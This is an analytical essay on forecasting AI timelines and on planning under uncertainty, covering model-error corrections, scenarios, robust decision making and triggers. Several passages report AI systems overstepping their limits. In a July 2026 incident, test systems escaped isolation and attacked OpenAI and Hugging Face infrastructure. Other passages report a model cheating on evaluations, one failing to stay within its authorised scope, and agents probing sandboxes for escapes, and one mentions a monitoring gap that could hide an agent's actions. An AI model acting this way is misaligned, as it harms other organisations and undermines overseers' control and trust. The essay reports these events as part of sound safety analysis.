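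The correction matters most when the model's probability is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Any such calculation is far more likely than that to contain a mistake. The correction also lowers high probabilities. With the same 80% and 15%, a model's 90% chance that AI will automate coding by some date falls to 75%.

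Flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying errors. In AI forecasting, people later found mistakes in the program that fitted the Chinchilla equation, in the simulation behind AI 2027 and in METR's time-horizon curve. But not every mistake spoils a forecast, so *c* should be the chance that the model is good enough for the question.

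A second model helps if it is independent of the first. If it also gives 1% and has a 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 4%, and the overall chance falls from 3.8% to about 1.6%. A second model that shared a hidden assumption with the first would help much less.

The 15% could be called arbitrary, and Ord and colleagues agree that this number is the hardest to estimate. But a forecaster who reports the model's 1% as the overall chance is in effect also choosing 1% for the case where the model is wrong, as the first row of the table shows.

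| Chance of the event if the model is wrong | 95% confidence in the model | 80% confidence | 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| 15% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| 40% | 3.0% | 8.8% | 16.6% |

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies more generally that risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

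Forecasters can also work backwards from a decision. Suppose a company would add safeguards if the overall chance of disaster exceeded 2%. If it has 80% confidence in a model that puts the chance at 1%, it only has to judge whether the chance would be above 6% if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues applied this method to the collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could claim that without a substantial further argument.

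The objection still has some force, because at 80% confidence a forecaster can get any answer from 0.8% to 20.8% by changing the disputed number. Publishing all three inputs is therefore better than publishing only the result, because readers can then substitute their own values.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several AI systems under reduced safeguards. The systems got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A research system that OpenAI had never released drove most of the activity, which no person had directed. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". By late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity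 by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The main timeline models had no variable for such conduct. The Chinchilla equation uses model size and the amount of training data, and Cotra's model uses a compute requirement, spending, compute prices and algorithmic efficiency. A month after the incident, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) presented their simple uplift model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Its three inputs could all stay the same while an AI system attacked another company.

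Li and colleagues come closer in an extension of their growth equation, which describes a race between AI capability and human oversight. They found that giving oversight a fixed share of effort does not change which of the two grows faster in the long run, except in one borderline case. Even this model tracks whether oversight keeps up with capability but has no variable for what an AI system does when oversight falls behind.

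There had been a hint in June, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often in METR's tests. METR counts cheating attempts as failures, so a forecaster who followed only the time horizon would have seen a weaker AI system and missed the sign that it broke rules. A separate record of cheating rates would have given forecasters a reason to ask what else such systems might do, although it would not have let them predict the attack.

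A story can include misconduct without an equation for it. In AI 2027, AI systems come to deceive the company that built them. The worst of this happens in the second half of 2027, after AI has taken over most of the research, whereas the Hugging Face incident happened while people still directed research at OpenAI. Readers could therefore learn about this kind of danger from the scenario, but they had reason to think they had more time.

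People can easily overlook even that warning when they grade the scenario. The AI Futures Project's headline percentage for the pace of progress covers only quantitative measures, so it leaves out events like the July attack. The project also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

### When developers slow down on purpose

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead stated on 16 August that their dates assumed progress as fast as technically feasible. Two days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had deliberately gone slower. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest systems intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

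In September another research system gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable systems. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

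These pauses contradict the assumption but hardly change the dates. Together the two training pauses lasted 25 days. Even if all progress had stopped for that long, it would have been set back by about a fifth of a doubling at METR's 131-day rate. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a newer system, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Monitoring may delay progress more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers. If it covered all of a company's computation, and computation grew 3.6-fold a year, it would cause a one-off delay of about seven weeks.

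Later slowdowns were longer, and no incident prompted them. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next AI system by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier system to build its successors, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that smaller research continues during the postponement and will make up part of the lost time.

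The 14-day wait matters more if new systems arrive quickly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased systems between July and October, or about one every six weeks. At that pace, 14 days is a third of the interval between systems, and 60 days is longer than the interval.

A forecaster can use the same formula to turn a forecast that assumes no slowdown into an overall one. Suppose there is a one-third chance of a slowdown, and AI has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by the end of 2027 without a slowdown and a 15% chance with one. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.15 × 1/3, or 45%.

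That calculation assumes slowdowns are equally likely whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. But in 2026, growing capabilities led to incidents and fears of worse ones, which led to pauses. If every slowdown happens in a future where AI would otherwise have reached the milestone in time, only 27% of futures (60 − 33) reach it without a slowdown. Adding the 5% that reach it despite a slowdown gives 32%. In that case, a forecaster who ignores the link between speed and slowdowns would overestimate the chance by 13 percentage points.

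Forecasts can themselves make a slowdown more likely. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers sometime in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also urged companies to pause or pace development. If companies follow that advice, the forecast's assumption no longer holds.

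### Listing excluded variables and imagining failure

A forecaster can look for omissions by listing a model's inputs, outputs and stated conditions, then considering everyone who could affect the outcome, including developers, governments, attackers and AI systems. For each omission, the forecaster can ask whether it could change the forecast date, and whether it could hurt people even if the date were right. The table applies this method to a forecast based on time horizons. Its third row uses METR's explanation, reported by Infobae, of why METR estimated a greater acceleration at Anthropic than the company did.

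| Left out of the forecast | Evidence from 2026 | Effect on the date | Danger even if the date is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised conduct | The attack on Hugging Face | Later, if it leads to restrictions | Yes |
| Deliberate pauses | OpenAI's training pauses, Anthropic's postponement | Later | Little |
| Unreleased AI systems | Counting more of them raised the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 times | Earlier | Yes, because outsiders cannot see what they should prepare for |
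| The cost of monitoring | About 20% extra computation where it applies | Later | Little, unless companies cut it to save money |

A list works best for things that modellers know about but have decided to neglect. Ord and colleagues describe the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, whose designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but they left out of their model what lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, would do.

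Forecasters can look for omissions by working backward from failure in a pre-mortem, a method associated with the psychologist Gary Klein. The group imagines a future date on which its forecast has failed badly, and each person privately writes down how that happened, so that the first speaker does not steer the rest. The group then merges the answers, picks the most plausible ones, and looks for an early sign of each. AI forecasters should do this at least twice, once for progress far faster than forecast and once for progress far slower, and perhaps a third time for a forecast that was right about the date but missed a disaster.

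The AI Futures Project did the same work after METR's November findings surprised the team. They listed reasons why their model might have been wrong but could not reach strong conclusions. A pre-mortem in August could have produced a similar list while there was still time to choose measurements that would distinguish between the reasons, although it would not have shown which reason was right.

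### Adversarial review

The people who built a model are badly placed to criticize it. Ord and colleagues suggest that a "blue" team make an objective assessment, that a "red" team of devil's advocates try to demonstrate a risk, and that the two teams repeatedly criticize each other's work. They also recommend that other people reproduce the calculations. Sarma and colleagues want similar reviews of influential AI forecasts, run by institutions independent of the companies the forecasts are about.

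A particle collider in New York, which ran for five years on the basis of a flawed safety report, shows why outsiders matter. The report relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but people can only observe a planet that has survived, however likely its destruction was. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this and obtained a bound on the risk that was even lower, so a flaw in a safety argument does not necessarily mean that there is a danger.

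For AI forecasts, the best evidence for such reviews is what critics have already found. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the Chinchilla fit without access to its original data, and titotal showed that one of AI 2027's simulations never used the curve its authors had fitted. Reviews of safeguards also found flaws in 2026. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, separately found several more weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified this.

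How much outsiders can find depends on their access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of Anthropic's faster AI development could help others speed up.

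### Prediction bands

Forecasters can easily explain away a surprise after the fact. To make this harder, they can publish a quantity, a date and the range they expect before the data arrive. They should also name the part of the model they will question if the result falls outside that range.

The AI Futures Project's August forecasts worked this way. Even Kokotajlo's, the most aggressive of the model-based distributions, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Lifland and colleagues inferred a factor of 1.7 from METR's report. Within five days they published new forecasts and acknowledged that their model had been wrong.

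Ord and colleagues' formula can be turned round to calculate how much a surprise should lower confidence. Suppose someone had been 80% confident in the August model, and thought the result had a 15% chance if the model was flawed and 4% if it was sound. The chance of a flaw rises from 20% to

$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.2}{0.15 \times 0.2 + 0.04 \times 0.8} = 48\%$$

The surprise depends on the measurement being accurate, though. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3 times, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If the total were 1.3 times, that share would put the speed-up from AI at only 1.24 times.

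Bands also produce false alarms. If a forecaster publishes 90% bands for ten independent quantities, the chance that at least one quantity falls outside its band is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, even if the model is perfect. With 99% bands the chance drops to 10%, but the wider bands will miss many real failures.

### Indicators that should move together

If AI research as a whole has sped up, several measures should rise faster at about the same time. A forecaster can write down which measures should speed up, how long each should take to do so, and what each kind of disagreement between them would mean. The main measures disagreed in 2026.

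Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 that Epoch AI measured from September 2024. METR's time horizons were still on their fast trend when the AI Futures Project reviewed them in April, but the values for the leading systems became unreliable in May. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that AI systems exceeded the earlier trend on cybersecurity tasks.

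Anthropic's internal data showed much more acceleration than the public index. On the company's own version of that index, its systems had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers gave 1.4.

These results have several possible explanations. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that unreleased systems rule out a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, though someone who sees only public systems could still believe in one. If he is right, the public index should rise faster as companies release comparable systems. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case Anthropic's growth should fall back towards that of other developers. METR also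 says that other companies may tune their systems more closely to benchmarks. The cybersecurity results may have a separate cause, and they matter for safety even if general progress has not sped up.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the newest internal system made them about 12 times as productive, while METR estimated that overall progress had only doubled. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers. But both estimates could be right if other parts of the research process had become the bottleneck.

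Agreement between the indicators would not be conclusive either. Most of them score tasks that a computer can check, so they could all rise together while AI systems' judgement lagged behind. A few months of data also cannot reliably distinguish steady progress from acceleration, as Li and colleagues showed.

### Blind spots and false alarms

All these methods work only if someone can imagine the problem or measure its effects. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out radioactive heating, which nobody had yet discovered. A pre-mortem or a red team of his contemporaries could not have named it, though they might have widened his range. Outsiders in 2026 had a similar difficulty with Anthropic's unreleased systems, except that some people did know about those systems.

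Searching harder for omitted threats also produces more alarms. Taken to an extreme, the thought that a model might be wrong could justify forbidding anything. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. An alarm about AI should likewise include some account of how the harm would happen. The Hugging Face incident now provides such an account for unauthorised attacks.

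False alarms can stop work. If OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive. OpenAI says that its wider security changes have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

When violations are rare, even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of a million runs are dangerous, and a monitor flags all of them along with 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10,100 alarms, of which 99% are false. Pausing at each alarm can still be worthwhile. If a pause costs $100,000 and prevents $100 million of damage when the alarm is real, pausing saves money on average as long as more than one alarm in a thousand is real. This calculation doesn't account for the fact that staff who have dismissed thousands of false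 alarms may examine the next one less carefully.

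## Planning with several scenarios

Governments and companies have to commit money and staff before the forecasting models give similar results, and probably before anyone can show which is right. They can still choose well by looking for plans that work under several forecasts rather than trying to pick the best forecast.

### Forecasts as scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend planning with several scenarios in their RAND report. They compare it with defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think one is unlikely. Planners should pick plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and for which current preparation is inadequate.

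AI systems wrote most of the report's text. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 produced drafts from the researchers' outlines in late 2025, and the researchers checked and revised them. The drafts contained outdated facts, conflated concepts and references to papers that did not exist, so each author checked every reference. At least one error remains, since the report describes one survey's result using another survey's definition. Using these AI systems also fits poorly with the report's advice that forecasters should be independent of the companies they study, because those companies built the systems. The researchers saw no sign that the drafting errors favoured any particular conclusion.

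They trace expert disagreement to three questions: whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI, how fast AI will improve once it reaches human level, and how fast the economy will adopt it. Experts fall into the three groups described earlier depending on their answers, and each group's view suggests a different policy.

| View | Expected dates | Policy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
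| Scaling maximalists | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s | Invest urgently in safety, prepare for rapid change |
| Paradigm shift advocates, nearer end | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s | Build capacity steadily, watch key indicators |
| Paradigm shift advocates, sceptical end | AGI in the 2050s or later | Govern narrow AI, avoid the cost of preparing too much |
| Economic sceptics | Economic change in the 2040s or later, whenever AGI arrives | Adjust labour policy as effects appear |

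Economic sceptics may accept any of the other groups' dates for AGI, so a planner should also consider early AGI with slow adoption. In that scenario, AI companies make rapid progress while the economy looks normal, and outsiders get little warning. The table has no row for a long lull in AI progress, which Sarma and colleagues consider possible but do not develop as a scenario.

Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment and growth in computing power as high among forecasting signals, the continuation of scaling laws as medium, and economic forecasts and specific dates as low. These ratings suggest that a planner could keep computing power growing in most scenarios and vary the dates and economic effects widely. The high rating for investment is doubtful because the ratings are supposed to reflect independence. Yet Sarma and colleagues point out that the biggest investors are often the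 companies making the boldest forecasts, and that some may invest only for fear of falling behind.

### What published scenarios vary

AI 2027 describes one path in great detail, whereas *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) draws six curves that all arguably fit METR's early data. METR's long-run trend meets Lifland's requirement for a superhuman coder in 2035, the faster growth of 2024–25 meets it in mid-2029, and a curve that levels off at a time horizon of ten hours never meets it. AI systems have since passed ten hours, but titotal chose that ceiling arbitrarily and endorsed none of the curves.

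In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord considers how the world may differ depending on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the American president and the leading AI companies will probably be the same as today. By 2035, a financial bubble may have ruined some of those companies, export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy.

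| Scenarios | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sarma and colleagues' expert views | The path to AGI and the speed of its effects | AI investment and progress continue |
| AI 2027 | Little before AI takes over research | Rapid progress, early dates |
| titotal's six curves | How the time horizon grows | The time horizon measures progress well |
| Ord's 2028 and 2035 | The date, politics, companies and chip supply | Transformative AI arrives |

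The curves help test whether a plan will be ready in time, and Ord's comparison helps test whether it will still suit the world when it is ready. These details affect what people recommend. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games held in 2024, participants' policy advice changed dramatically with their definition of AGI and how much time they thought they had.

### Running a plan through many futures

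Robust decision making is a systematic way to test a plan against far more futures than anyone could write scenarios for. Lempert and Popper date it to the early 1990s, when they were working at RAND on climate change and eastern Europe's move to market economies.

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe the method as running the analysis backward. An ordinary analysis predicts the future and then picks the best plan for it. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails, in four steps:

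1. Decision-makers agree on their goals, their options and what they are uncertain about.
2. A computer calculates how the plan performs under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions.
3. Analysts look for the conditions that separate the failures from the successes.
4. Decision-makers revise the plan to address those conditions and weigh the improvement against its cost, then repeat the steps if necessary.

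A water agency in southern California used the method on its 25-year plan. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures, meaning it cost at least 20% more than the best estimate. Six quantities were uncertain, but high costs required three conditions together: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of that rain reaching underground supplies, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than expected. The agency could keep its near-term actions but check every five years, and change the plan if the gap between projected supply and demand had grown too large. That alone cut the failures to about 30. Adding more recycling and storage of water from wet years cut them to 25.

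The same test works on a small scale with the time horizon. Suppose a government plans to open an AI testing centre at the start of 2028, and AI systems become dangerous at a horizon of either a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours). Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, METR's three doubling times give these dates:

| Doubling time | Dangerous at 167 hours | Dangerous at 2,000 hours |
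|---|---|---|
| 196 days | February 2028, centre open | January 2030, centre open |
| 131 days | June 2027, too late | September 2028, centre open |
| 89 days | January 2027, too late | November 2027, too late |

The plan fails in three of the six cases. With the shortest doubling time, it fails at both thresholds. With the middle doubling time, it fails only if the danger threshold is one working month. Opening a small unit with borrowed staff in March 2027 would fix two of the three failures. Finding this improvement did not require deciding which doubling time was right.

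The test covers only the assumptions that someone includes. When Congress debated whether to renew federal terrorism insurance in 2007, two government agencies assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, and concluded that the insurance would cost taxpayers money. Lempert and colleagues describe a RAND analysis that let the payment vary from nothing to full compensation and found that the insurance would save taxpayers money across a wide range of assumptions.

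Sarma and colleagues recommend "robust" investments in technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, monitoring and international coordination, because these are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. But they concede that under the shortest credible timelines many of these preparations would not be ready in time. A plan based on these investments therefore also needs measures that work within months.

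### Choosing by regret

Testing can leave several plans, each best in a different future. One way to choose among them without assigning probabilities to the futures is to compare their regret. A plan's regret in a given future is the value of the best plan for that future minus its own value there. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

The values in this table are invented, in arbitrary units of benefit minus cost, with regret in brackets. A sprint spends the whole budget on quick safeguards, a slow build spends it on research and institutions, and a staged plan starts with cheap safeguards and expands if AI progresses quickly. The expected values use probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40% for the three timelines.

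| Plan | AI within 5 years | AI in 5 to 15 years | AI after 15 years | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 100 (0) | 40 (40) | 10 (80) | 80 | 40 |
| Slow build | 10 (90) | 80 (0) | 90 (0) | 90 | 70 |
| Staged | 70 (30) | 65 (15) | 60 (30) | 30 | 64 |

The staged plan has the smallest maximum regret, so it is the minimax regret choice, while the slow build has the highest expected value. The slow build is almost worthless if AI comes early, but the chance of that is only 20%. If that chance changes and the two later timelines split the rest equally, the slow build has the highest expected value below 27%, the staged plan from 27% to 56%, and the sprint above 56%. A planner can therefore use the table without an exact probability if the credible estimates all fall within one of those ranges.

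Minimax regret does not account for how likely each timeline is, so it would still select the staged plan if early AI had a one-in-a-million chance. Adding a plan that nobody wants can also change the result. Suppose a fourth plan is worth 160 if AI arrives after 15 years and nothing otherwise. The staged plan's largest regret rises to 100 while the slow build's stays at 90, so the rule now selects the slow build. Expected value would rank the original three plans as before. Regret is better used to show how badly each plan could turn out than to make the final choice.

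### Triggers

A staged plan needs a rule for when to expand. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, recommend building such rules into policies from the start. Their example from climate policy is a safety valve that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive.

Sarma and colleagues propose revising the assumptions behind longer AI timelines if AI systems either complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

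Both triggers need more detail to be usable. The one for software projects doesn't specify a success rate. Opus 4.6's horizon was about ten times as long at 50% success as at 80%, a gap that takes more than a year to close at METR's 131-day doubling time. The trigger also needs a rule for scoring cheating, since GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed a two-week threshold (80 hours) if cheating counted as success but missed it if cheating counted as failure. The research trigger needs a defined measure, because by August 2026 AI wrote well over half of Anthropic's approved code but led only about a quarter of its research and development. A usable trigger specifies the measure, the scoring rule, who takes the measurement and how often, and what someone must do when the measure crosses the threshold.

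It also has to leave enough time to respond. If a response must be in place when the horizon reaches *H\**, preparing and measuring take a total time *L*, and the horizon doubles every *d*, the trigger can be no higher than

$$H_{\text{trigger}} = H^* \times 2^{-L/d}$$

Suppose a response must be ready by the time AI systems reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, takes 12 months to prepare, and depends on a measurement that arrives two months late. The trigger, meaning the measured horizon at which preparation starts, must then be at most about 440 hours if the horizon doubles every 196 days, 210 hours if it doubles every 131 days, and 72 hours if it doubles every 89 days. A trigger of two working weeks (80 hours) leaves enough time at the two slower rates but comes about two weeks late at the fastest. If the danger instead starts at a horizon of one working month, the trigger should have been about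 18 hours at the 131-day rate. AI systems could reportedly finish tasks of a working week by November 2026, so preparation should already have started under that trigger.

Measurements that cover only public AI systems will come even later, because companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Annual reviews are also too slow, since the horizon grows almost sevenfold in a year at the middle rate. The International AI Safety Report, an annual assessment first published in January 2025, needed two extra updates that autumn to keep up with AI's abilities, according to Sarma and colleagues.

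They still warn against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional exams and scored near-perfectly on hard benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy, partly because thresholds are hard to choose in advance and people dispute what they mean once AI crosses them. That record also supports using trip wires, since governments had not committed to doing anything when AI reached those milestones. A reasonable compromise is a trigger that requires named officials to make a decision within, say, 30 days, but leaves the choice to them.

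The right kind of trigger also depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues propose triggering security measures when an AI system shows dangerous abilities before its release, and support for workers when job losses are observed. But new unemployment benefits can take years to legislate and set up, so a government has to build the system before job losses trigger it.

### A plan for any date

Google DeepMind, a leading AI developer, has published a safety plan that does not assume a particular date for the arrival of powerful AI. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are highly uncertain about the timing but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, consisting mainly of safeguards that developers could quickly add to how they already build AI. Examples include training a system to refuse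 harmful requests, monitoring how people use it and restricting who has access. Some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

Working backward from this plan to its assumptions shows when it would fail. The plan assumes that AI's abilities won't jump far ahead when computing power and research effort increase gradually, so developers can find flaws in their safeguards before the stakes become too high. Progress could still be fast in calendar time. If AI research accelerates sharply, Shah and colleagues expect to need AI systems to do some of the safety work, so the plan would then depend on whether those systems can be trusted to do it.

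The safeguards might also not work for AI built in a very different way. If the paradigm shift advocates are right, developers may have to replace many of the safeguards, though they would probably have more time to do so. The anytime approach would lead to some regret if AI arrives late, because researchers could have used the extra years to develop stronger methods. It also does not address harms that arise from the interaction of many people, companies and AI systems, so a government would need other plans for those.

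### Acting on a flawed forecast

titotal concluded from the flaws in AI 2027's timeline models that people should not base life decisions on them. The post offers no alternative model. It instead advises plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" and warns against actions that could backfire badly if the forecast is wrong. Ben West, a commenter, asked how people should make decisions if no model meets titotal's standard.

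Defenders of acting on such forecasts add that someone who changes nothing is in effect relying on another forecast, usually the unstated one that AI will not disrupt their plans. The consequences of being wrong matter more here than whether someone acts. A student who leaves university for a job in AI safety loses something if AI arrives late, but can usually go back. Another commenter worried that AI 2027 could be used to justify policies that worsen relations between the United States and China and raise the risk of war, which nobody could undo. Such policies need much stronger evidence than a career change does.

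A harder objection is that a good robust plan may not exist. Someone who expects AGI within three years might try to influence the current government, while someone who expects it in 30 might spend a decade becoming an expert. A person who tries to do both may do neither well.

Ord's own forecast for the arrival of advanced AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He argues that Forethought's readers should treat lasting disagreement among experts as a reason for a similarly broad distribution. He also argues that the community working on AI risks needs a portfolio of work, spread across many people, that covers both early and late arrival.

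He gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first. If that would make the book worthless, the risk cuts its expected value by 20%. The book is still the better choice if, when it succeeds, it is worth more than 1.25 times as much as a project that has an immediate effect. This threshold depends on the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast at the time for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. If the chance that AI arrives first is more than 50%, the book would have to be worth more than twice as much as the quicker project.

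Ord also acknowledges that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes quick projects more valuable. Even so, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, taking AI timelines into account will leave it the best about half the time. He wants governments and academics to prepare more for early AI, but suspects that people already working on AI risks neglect slower projects such as founding research fields and training students. He is unsure about this because nobody has a complete picture of their work.

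A large community can meet the objection with a portfolio, but a person with one career or a government with one chance to pass a law cannot. They can still consider what others are doing and prepare for a scenario that others have neglected.

### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Critics of scenario planning can object that planners cannot set priorities using scenarios that have no probabilities. A ministry that can afford only one of two programmes gains little from hearing that both address a plausible future. Scenario planning also tends to rely on unstated probabilities. Judging a scenario "plausible" requires a rough sense of how likely it is, and counting failures across 200 futures gives more weight to the conditions the analysts sampled most often.

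Without probabilities, spending on precaution also has no natural limit, as Sarma and colleagues accept. The costs of precaution are harder to see, because nobody can count the research projects or companies that a premature rule prevented.

Priorities depend on likelihood, but a planner often needs much less than a full forecast to set them. Suppose two programmes cost the same. One would prevent $1 billion of damage if AI progress is fast, and the other would prevent $200 million if it is slow. The first is the better choice if fast progress is more than one-fifth as likely as slow progress. Forecasters who put the chance of fast progress at 30% and 70% would both choose the first, without settling their dispute or averaging their forecasts. If others put it at 5%, they would choose the second, and evidence about that disagreement becomes worth paying for.
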